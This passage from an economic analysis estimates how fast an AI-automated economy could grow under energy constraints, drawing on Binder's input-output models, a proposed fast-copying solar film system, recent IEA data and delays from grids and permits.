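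The last row removes things that companies buy only because they employ people. The largest saving is on office buildings, with smaller ones on drivers' cabs and payroll services. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also considers cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's later years are worth almost nothing. Older production methods, which used more workers and fewer machines, could also help once robots make labour cheap. With all these changes and realistic construction delays, Binder puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

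None of these changes makes energy easier to get. As the rest of the economy needs less equipment, the energy industry's equipment becomes a larger share of the total.

### Costlier oil and gas

An economy growing this fast would soon have to drill deeper wells in poorer deposits. To estimate the effect, Binder starts from the rate of 0.79 and multiplies the equipment that the oil and gas industry needs per unit of output, leaving everything else unchanged.

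| Equipment per unit of oil and gas | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 2 times | 0.73 | 11 months |
| 5 times | 0.58 | 14 months |
| 10 times | 0.41 | 20 months |
| 20 times | 0.23 | 3 years |

This tests only part of the effect of a declining energy return, because Binder's multipliers don't change how much fuel extraction burns. The part tested is probably the more harmful one, since needing more equipment slowed growth far more than higher fuel use did in the two-sector model.

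The multipliers therefore can't be converted into energy returns. A tenfold rise in equipment might accompany a small or a large fall in the return, depending on how much more fuel the wells burned.

Needing more equipment to produce energy slows growth more here than in the two-sector model. Multiplying the requirement by ten roughly halves the growth rate, compared with a one-third reduction in the two-sector model, even though the increase applies only to oil and gas and not to power stations. Doubling the requirement lowers the rate by about 7 percent, which suggests that oil and gas account for about 7 percent of all equipment in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 4 percent for the whole energy sector in the two-sector model. The share is larger because heavy industry uses a lot of fuel and the total no longer includes houses and shops.

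Depletion of metal ores matters much less. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, the rate would still be 0.77.

For oil, the first doubling of equipment could come quickly. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that roughly a third of past extraction, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and machines that exist today. Building a second set would take another 500 billion barrels, or 700 to 1,000 billion including the oil burned for transport and other purposes during construction. By then, each barrel would take about twice as much equipment to extract as it does now.

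Expanding the economy fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, far more than remain. At a growth rate of 0.79 per year, fivefold growth takes only two years. An automated economy that started at a hundredth of the size of today's world economy would take about six years longer to reach that point, because it would first have to grow to today's size. Either way, a growth rate based on 2017 oil production could hold for only a short period.

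Other fossil fuels would last longer. A fivefold expansion would use about 300 trillion of the remaining 790 trillion cubic metres of natural gas, and there is enough coal for a much larger economy than that. Factories can turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, although replacing oil this way would need a huge number of new plants. Binder expects the effect on the climate to limit the use of coal and gas before supplies run out.

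### Electricity in place of fuel

*The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy that has stopped burning fossil fuels by replacing fuel with electricity in every industry. It takes the costs of power plants from projections by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Each row of the table shows the case where a single technology supplies all the electricity.

| Source of electricity | Maximum growth rate, 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
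|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

At 2030 costs, solar panels alone lower the maximum from 0.79 to 0.68, and batteries lower it further to 0.45, a larger drop than the panels cause. Four hours of storage would not keep a steelworks running through the night, so a solar-powered economy would need more batteries, or it would have to stop its factories at night and lose much of the gain from running them around the clock.

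Nuclear plants work at night, but they take years to build, and the table does not account for that delay. If a company spreads its spending evenly over five years, the average dollar is spent two and a half years before the plant produces anything. In an economy growing at 0.5 a year, counting the growth lost during that time more than triples the plant's cost.

Binder also assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, which makes all four electric economies look better than they probably would be. The ratio is reasonable for an electric motor that replaces an engine. But a furnace already turns most of its fuel into heat, as the comparison of gas boilers and electric heaters showed, and a fast-growing economy would have many furnaces. At three to one, the switch raises electricity demand by 42 percent. If one unit of electricity replaced only one and a half units of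 fuel on average, demand would rise by 84 percent, and the economy would need correspondingly more power plants.

By this calculation, an economy that ran on solar power with batteries in 2030 would grow more slowly (0.45) than one whose oil and gas wells needed five times as much equipment as today's (0.58). Without storage, either wind or solar would allow faster growth than those wells. Whether leaving fossil fuels would slow growth in the long run therefore depends mostly on how cheaply the economy can store electricity, or how well its factories can adjust their operations to the weather.

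### Payback times and free energy

Binder also calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long new capacity must run to produce as much of the industry's own product as its construction used, including what suppliers used. For steel, this is the time new steelworks need to replace the steel used to build them. The calculation starts from the leaner economy, without offices, that could grow by 1.15 a year.

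| Industry | Payback time on today's energy mix | Payback time on solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Each payback time limits how fast the economy can grow, because the payback time multiplied by the growth rate is the share of output that goes into expansion, and that share can't exceed 1. With a payback time of 1.57 years, the growth rate can't exceed 1/1.57, or about 0.64 a year.

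The whole economy grows more slowly than that, at 0.48 per year, because steelworks and machine shops also need electricity to expand. At that rate, building new solar farms takes 75 percent of all electricity, leaving a quarter for everything else. The annual energy return is then at most 1.3, yet the economy doubles every 17 months.

With today's energy mix, energy again has the longest payback times, but they are not a real obstacle. A payback time of 41 days would allow oil and gas extraction to grow at a rate of 9 per year, about eight times as fast as the whole economy.

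These short payback times understate the importance of energy because each counts only the industry's own product. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy that users buy, so most of the energy used to build a conventional power station is fuel from other industries. In the solar economy, all energy is supplied as electricity, so all of it is counted. Part of the increase from 30 days to 1.57 years comes from this difference in accounting, and the rest comes from the large amount of equipment that solar farms need before they produce anything.

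A better test is to make energy free by setting every industry's energy purchases to zero. When Binder does this, the economy's maximum growth rate on today's energy mix rises from 1.15 to about 1.5, and the doubling time falls from 7.2 months to 5.5. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth. The need for energy thus lowers the maximum growth rate by a little under a quarter. In the two-sector model, making energy free raised the maximum growth rate by even less, from 24 to 26 percent.

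The solar economy's loss would be much larger. It differs from the other economy only in its energy supply, so it should reach roughly the same rate of 1.5 if energy were free. Its actual maximum of 0.48 is about a third of that.

The size of the solar penalty is uncertain, however, because Binder's two calculations give different results. In the earlier one, solar power without storage at 2023 costs lowered the maximum by 23 percent, from 0.79 to 0.61. In the later one, it lowers the maximum by 58 percent, from 1.15 to 0.48. An economy without offices should grow faster on the same panels, so the difference must come from how the two calculations represent solar farms and the demand for electricity. Real panels have payback times of one to two and a half years, which imply a maximum between 0.4 and 1 a year and are consistent with either result.

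On either calculation, better machine tools or steelworks would speed up a solar economy's growth only up to a point. Binder's range of 1 to 2 a year for existing methods assumes the energy supply of the historical tables. With an energy payback time of 1.57 years, a solar economy could not grow faster than 0.64 a year, however efficient its other industries became, unless the panels took less energy to make.

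### A solar system designed for fast copying

The less durable solar system that Binder proposes only has to last one year. Its panel is a plastic film containing two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Machines unroll the film on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and would take about 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place, it would deliver 40 watts on average, so counting only the film, it would generate as much energy as was used to make it in a little over a day.

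A usable system also needs cables, voltage converters, a transmission line and storage. The table shows the energy each part takes if the electricity travels 1,000 kilometres.

| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt of average output | Time to pay it back |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Storage | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
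| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The savings come from using less material rather than from better chemistry. The figures are based on the energy now needed to make each kilogram of aluminium or plastic. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for that energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants are already within a factor of about two of it. If every material reached its minimum, the whole system would take 3.4 days to produce as much energy as was used to build it.

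The system would return 35 times the energy put into it over its one-year life, compared with 10 to 25 times for today's panels over 25 years. This ratio is only moderately higher, but the system would recover the energy put into it 35 to 90 times faster.

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow growth of 35 a year, or a doubling every week, if the factories that make the system already existed. In a growing economy, someone has to build them too. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, embodies as much energy as passes through it in 16 days in the form of metal. Equipment in an economy that grows at a rate *g* has an average age of 1/*g*, so faster growth leaves less time to spread the cost of a factory over its output. Adding up 36 processes, Binder gets

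*g* × *T* + *g*² × *S* = 1

where *T* is the payback time of 10.4 days and *S*, which is 154 days squared, measures the energy embodied in the factories. The solution is 0.054 a day, or 20 a year.

| What the estimate includes | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system alone | 35 | 7 days |
| Factories as well | 20 | 13 days |
| Factories and production delays | 16 | 16 days |
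| Factories with as much equipment as today's, no delays | 7.8 | 32 days |

The delays in the third row include the wait for sunrise before a new solar field can start and the two to five weeks needed to build most factories. Even if every shipment between plants took up to 12 days, the doubling time would be at most about a month.

These are design targets, and several parts of the system are unproven. Manufacturers don't yet make stacked perovskite cells on a large scale, and the film has to keep out moisture for a year. The storage uses iron-air batteries with a catalyst that researchers have shown to work for only hundreds of hours. Anthropic's Claude models also supplied many of the engineering estimates, including the factories' weights and construction times.

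The conclusion that energy need not be the bottleneck can hold despite large errors in those estimates. If the panels, lines, storage and factories all took ten times as much energy as Binder assumes, the formula would still allow growth of about 3 a year, a doubling every 81 days. No other part of the economy could grow that fast using existing methods. Energy would hold growth to 1.1 a year only if the estimates were about 30 times too low. Today's solar installations take about 200 times as much energy as the film with its cables and converters, so the conclusion depends on achieving most of the proposed saving, but not all of it.

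Growth at the maximum rate could not last long. The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. If a solar supply of that size doubled every 16 days, it would pass 100 terawatts in about six weeks. By then, the design would have used up known reserves of caesium and iodine. Within five months it would cover all the land on Earth. Other materials could replace caesium, and seawater contains iodine, but land has no substitute. Binder also thinks that robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains than solar film, might limit growth sooner than energy.

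### Robot doubling times and the payback objection

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast robots could multiply, but does not model the energy supply separately. One of its estimates is based on how long a dollar's worth of factory equipment takes to produce a dollar of value, and gives a doubling time of about a year or less.

Their other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does as much work as six manual workers who each earn $40,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. Accounting for the need to build new factories quickly, instead of renting existing ones, raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. AI systems that replace managers and engineers could bring it back down to about one year. Allowing for uncertainty, Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doublings to take on the order of a few years.

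They then extrapolate from the way costs usually fall as production grows. If robot production grew a billionfold, the doubling time would fall to a few days in their conservative case and a few hours in their middle case. They warn that this extrapolation leaves out factories and other equipment, which might improve more slowly.

Solar power would not support doublings every few hours. Binder's most favourable case has panels right beside the factories, no storage, and materials produced with only the thermodynamic minimum of energy. With unavoidable processing delays, the energy supply would take almost a day to double, even if the factories took no energy to build.

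A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that energy would limit growth much earlier. Solar panels take one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make them, according to a review the reader cited, and a wind turbine in Brazil took about half a year. The reader concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year, and that storage and the factory's own machinery would probably raise this to several years.

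The objection is broadly right about current technology, and Binder's ceiling of 0.64 a year for today's panels supports it. But the objection slightly overstates the limit. New panels start supplying energy to make more panels as soon as they are in place, so growth compounds before any single panel has generated as much energy as it took to make. With an energy payback time of one year, the energy supply could double in 0.69 years, or about eight months.

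Another commenter replied that nothing in physics requires a panel to take a year, and pointed to duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in a few days on sunlight. The objector mostly agreed, but expected fragility to set the limit, since a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless. Binder's stapled film would have to survive windstorms too.

A third commenter made an independent estimate from the weight of machinery. Making a kilogram of typical equipment takes about 100 megajoules, and a kilogram of equipment produces or uses 1 to 10 watts. The commenter concluded that an industrial system could double in several months to a year. Dividing the energy by the power gives a wider range, from about four months to three years, which includes the energy payback times of most of today's solar panels.

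An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks. The time is that short mainly because the engineer made everything five times smaller, and smaller machines finish their work sooner. Shrinking the equipment would not speed up the energy supply. A smaller panel collects no more sunlight per square metre, and smelting a kilogram of metal takes at least as much energy in a small furnace as in a large one.

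Mines and wells could also delay the energy supply, because panels need metals and power stations need fuel. One critic of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a new mine takes more than four years to plan and build, after a decade or more of exploration. One of the two authors replied that robots could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the previous one, so supply would keep up with an economy doubling every year.

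That is possible, but waiting lowers the maximum rate. A rough estimate combines the earlier formula for delays, applied to a three-year wait, with the multipliers that Binder calculated for all mining and drilling. If all the spending came at the start of the three years, the maximum rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.5 a year. If companies spread the spending evenly, the rate would be about 0.64.

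All these estimates describe what an automated economy could do if its owners reinvested everything. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented there that the analyses show rapid growth is possible but reveal little about how likely it is. Binder calculates that if owners reinvested half of output and consumed the rest, the economy would double every 20 months instead of every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that today's economy, which makes mostly consumer goods and services, would take about five years to double for the first time even if it put 13 percent of GDP into automated industry.

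## How fast today's economy could redirect its energy surplus

A fully automated American economy would probably need four to five years to double its energy supply for the first time, even if it could later double it every year or two. The first doubling would take longer because today's industries mostly serve consumers, and the industries that make the machinery, metals and buildings needed for power stations would have to expand first.

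The earlier estimate that the world of 2018 could have raised net investment tenfold assumed that factories making consumer goods could switch to making equipment. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder drops this assumption and calculates how long an economy would take to build the factories it lacks. Binder still assumes that robots and AI systems can do all the work from the first day and that every industry keeps its present production methods.

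### A new sector inside the old economy

Binder starts with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of GDP into a new automated sector every year. The new sector reinvests everything it makes, while the old economy stays the same size. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which takes

time to double = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *g* × *v*/*s*)

where *g* is the new sector's maximum growth rate, *v* the value of the equipment needed per dollar of yearly output and *s* the share of GDP that investors put in.

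This formula gives the five years mentioned earlier for the first doubling with an investment of 13 percent of GDP, and about twelve years with only 0.1 percent. As an illustration, a growth rate of 0.6 a year and $3 of equipment per dollar of output give similar results of 4.5 and 12.5 years. The new sector then doubles every 1.2 years, so halving the investment lengthens the wait by only about 1.2 years. Halving the growth rate instead lengthens it from 4.5 years to almost 7.

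The 13 percent is what Americans now invest in buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats it as a rough upper limit. This limit is generous because much of that investment replaces things that have worn out. If two-thirds of it went to replacement, as in the world economy in 2018, only about 4 percent of GDP would be available without letting the old economy decay. With the same illustrative numbers otherwise, the first doubling would then take a little over six years.

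### A plan for 71 industries

Binder's main model divides the American economy into 71 industries, with no separate automated sector, because finding the best path for all 398 industries would take too long. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and new equipment must come from the output left after running needs, replacement and consumption. Consumption and net exports stay at their present levels.

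Over a long period, the planner's ultimate goal makes little difference to most of the plan. Whether the aim is the most electricity or the most shoes, the quickest way is to move to the mix of industries that grows fastest, stay with it, and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by detouring to a turnpike, or motorway.

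Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, which are mostly electricity supply but also include gas distribution and water. Every other industry needs energy, and utilities expand more slowly than any other industry that matters for growth.

| Scenario | Maximum growth rate per year | Utilities double | Reach 4 times | Reach 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 0.57 | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
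| Robots and computing cost money | 0.53 | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same, with equipment running around the clock | 0.71 | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Providing robots and computing adds only a few months to the timeline. Running equipment day and night shortens it by almost two years, because existing factories can then supply more steel and machinery from the start.

In the middle scenario, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. At the maximum growth rate, a doubling would take 1.3 years. The extra time is mostly a one-time delay while the economy changes what it makes. After two or three doublings, its mix of industries is close to the one that grows fastest.

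Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. The country makes so little of both, compared with what rapid growth requires, that doubling them takes only a small part of its steel and construction work. Utilities take longer to expand because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less to redirect towards them, and because each additional unit of output needs a lot of equipment.

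The number of robots does not hold the economy back. It passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if equipment runs around the clock. Binder compares this with the research group Epoch AI's estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

Dismantling the existing economy for parts would hardly help either. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it housing, shops and other things that a machine economy wouldn't need. But people still use most of it, and a house contains little that is useful in a steelworks. Even if the planner could recover the full value of everything it demolished, utilities would double at most a few months sooner. Asking households to put off buying cars and appliances would make almost no difference, since durable goods are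 less than 2 percent of consumption.

### Construction delays and savings

The calculation so far treats new factories as producing from the moment they are paid for, so Binder adds a delay between investment and first output. The fastest builders of large industrial plants now take about six months from groundbreaking to production, while most factories take one to two years. Binder expects an average delay of roughly four to six months, assuming that robots build around the clock and that machines can be delivered much faster than buildings can be built.

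The next table combines such delays with limits on how much of its output the economy invests. All the figures are for equipment that runs around the clock. Each cell shows the time until utilities double, followed by the time until they double again.

| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 years | 4.1, then 1.9 years | 5.6, then 2.2 years |
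| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 years | 4.3, then 2.3 years | 5.8, then 2.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 years | 5.3, then 3.2 years | 6.7, then more than 3.3 years |

A one-year delay adds more than three years to the first doubling. New power stations need turbines from new machine works, which need steel from new steelworks, so the delay recurs at each stage. Binder finds that the time to double rises roughly in line with the delay. If that continued beyond the cases in the table, the first doubling would take about nine years with an average delay of two years.

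Investing more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up the transition. At first, the economy is short of machine works and steelworks, and spending less on restaurant meals doesn't make the existing ones produce more. Even with consumption frozen, the planner needs about two years to find productive uses for 60 percent of output. By the fourth year, however, investment in the same scenario approaches 90 percent of output, and from then on a lower savings rate slows growth.

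Very low savings slow the first doubling. If the economy never invests more than 20 percent of its output, utilities take almost six years to double, assuming no construction delay. That case deserves more attention than Binder gives it, because Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Investing 50 percent of output would require either a big change in behaviour or automated factories whose owners reinvest most of their income.

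Binder also tests steady growth in consumption, which can't start at once because some industries already devote their entire surplus to consumers and have to build capacity first. After a one-year wait, even fast consumption growth only delays the doubling of utilities from 2.4 to 3.2 years. People who accept the wait end up consuming more, because consumption on the paths where the economy saves 60 to 80 percent overtakes the others within a few years.

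### What present growth implies

World energy supply is growing far more slowly than in any of these scenarios. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), energy demand grew by 1.3 percent in 2025, slightly below the previous decade's average. Electricity demand is growing faster, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6 percent worldwide in 2026 and close to 2 percent in the United States. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) reports that wind and solar power grew by 18 percent in 2025.

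| | Yearly growth | Doubling time if growth continued |
|---|---|---|
| World energy demand | 1.3% | 54 years |
| American electricity demand | about 2% | 35 years |
| World electricity demand | 3.6% | 20 years |
| World wind and solar output | 18% | 4 years |

Wind and solar have grown at nearly that pace for a decade, increasing fivefold, while coal grew by 6 percent, oil by 9 percent and gas by 21 percent. Wind and solar could grow so fast partly because they started small, as machinery and metals did in Binder's model. Solar panels generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, a little over 8 percent of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

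Solar power's growth is also becoming closer to linear. Output rose by a record 600 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects about the same increase in both 2026 and 2027. The agency's forecast for 2026 to 2031, reported in Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026), averages about 0.6 terawatts of new panels a year, nearly the same as in 2025. The world had about 2.8 terawatts of panels at the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). If additions stayed at 0.6 terawatts a year, the first doubling would take less than five years and the second more than nine. In a self-reproducing economy, yearly additions would instead grow along with the total.

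Doubling the world's electricity supply in four years would take an average increase of about 7,150 TWh a year. That is twelve times the record increase in solar output and about eight times the increase from all sources in 2025. If solar panels with an energy payback time of one to two and a half years supplied this increase, making them would use 6 to 15 percent of the world's energy. The annual energy return would fall for a while. The world could spare that much energy, but it doesn't have enough factories to make that many panels.

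The cost would be high but conceivable. The IEA expects spending on solar power to total $365 billion in 2026 (*Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, 2026). At the same cost per unit of new output, adding 7,150 TWh of annual output each year would cost about $4.3 trillion annually, before storage and power lines. By comparison, the IEA expects total energy investment of $3.4 trillion in 2026, up 5 percent from 2025 (*World Energy Investment 2026*, 2026). If it kept growing at 5 percent a year, total investment would double in 14 years.

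Present growth understates what is physically possible because demand is holding it back. The IEA attributes the slow growth of 2025 to a weaker economy, less need for cooling and more efficient equipment, rather than to a lack of fuel or power stations. Weak demand also limits solar. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF cut its forecast for 2026 from 649 to 556 gigawatts at the end of November. China accounts for most of the cut. Developers there must now compete in auctions instead of receiving fixed payments, and many countries have more solar power at midday than they can use. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) also attributes the expected fall to policy changes and forecasts that growth will resume in 2027.

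Batteries could store some of that midday power, and they are already expanding at close to the pace Binder calculates. The world added almost 110 gigawatts of storage in 2025, about 40 percent more than the year before.

### Grids, permits and scarce equipment

Connecting new power stations to their users now takes far longer than the half-year in Binder's central case. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives 18 to 24 months for building a data centre, two to four years for getting a large transformer, and seven to ten years or more for completing a high-voltage transmission line, including choosing a route, environmental review and lawsuits.

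According to the IEA's *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*, 1,500 gigawatts of renewable projects at an advanced stage were waiting for a grid connection in 2023, five times the wind and solar capacity added worldwide the previous year. Grid spending has since risen and should approach $550 billion in 2026, almost 20 percent more than in 2025. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, grid spending must rise by 50 percent by 2030 just to meet expected demand, which would grow far less than in any of Binder's scenarios.

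Gas turbines are scarce too. Orders for new gas-fired power stations reached a 25-year high in 2025, partly because of data centres, and the IEA reports that demand from the United States and the Middle East leaves few turbines for other countries. The shortage matters for Binder's timetable, which expands utilities with the methods of 2017, when most American electricity came from fossil fuels. Solar power wouldn't need the turbines, but it would need more equipment overall, which would probably lengthen the first doubling.

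Some of these waits are physical and some are legal. Robots could build more transformer factories, and a manufacturer can shorten a queue by adding production lines, but neither would speed up permits. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* assumes that advanced AI eliminates regulatory delays entirely, and the half-year delay in Part 2 is too short to include much time for them. AI systems could prepare an environmental assessment in an afternoon, but a court or a council would still decide when to rule on it.

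### Objections and replies

The 71-industry model probably makes the change look easier than it would be, because it assumes that any equipment within an industry can make any of that industry's products. American statistics group transformers with household appliances, so the model in effect lets a washing-machine factory make transformers, which are now among the items in shortest supply.

Computer chips raise the same problem. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* wrote that many people expect slow growth in chip production to hold back an industrial explosion. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that making chips takes only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that companies can make up for long production times by building more factories. But Binder conceded that a shortage could be hidden inside a larger industry. Binder's argument is stronger for a mature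 machine economy than for the first few years, when the chip factories don't exist yet.

Real economies also have no planner who knows the best path and gets everyone to follow it. In Binder's account, prices would do much of the coordinating. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, physical goods would become more expensive, and idle factories would restart because production paid better. This would push investment in the right direction, but it would not prevent the mistakes of any investment boom, such as building robot factories before there is enough power to run them.

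Input-output tables have produced useful forecasts. In 1945, Leontief used them to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percent. But the economy of 1950 still made mostly the same kinds of things as before. The transition to maximum growth would change the mix of industries far more, and no forecast from these tables has been tested against a change that large.

Binder also gives little weight to slow adoption. Nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years for companies to adopt it would hardly change the date of an industrial explosion. That is a fair point about the date, but three years of slow adoption would make the transition much longer, turning a first doubling of four years into one of seven. The transition could be shorter if companies had already built many robot and machinery factories before full automation,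 as the rush for data centres and turbines suggests they might, because the economy would have less catching up to do.

Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost their other tasks could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Labour shortages would therefore not affect the first four doublings. This assumes that displaced office workers can do the remaining work and are willing to move to where it is.

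When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview, he objected that possible growth need not be likely. That objection applies here too, because the times in the tables depend on owners choosing to reinvest and governments letting them build. Binder replies that restraint would be unstable. If one American state banned the robots, factories would be built in the next one, and if the United States gave them up while China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base.

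This makes it likely that someone would build an automated economy, but it is weaker evidence of how soon that economy would matter for world energy supply. A country with 1 percent of the world's energy would need almost seven doublings to produce as much as the world does today. With a half-year construction delay, that would take about twelve years even if the country reinvested all it could. Its rivals would have that long to stop it or, as Binder expects, to join in.
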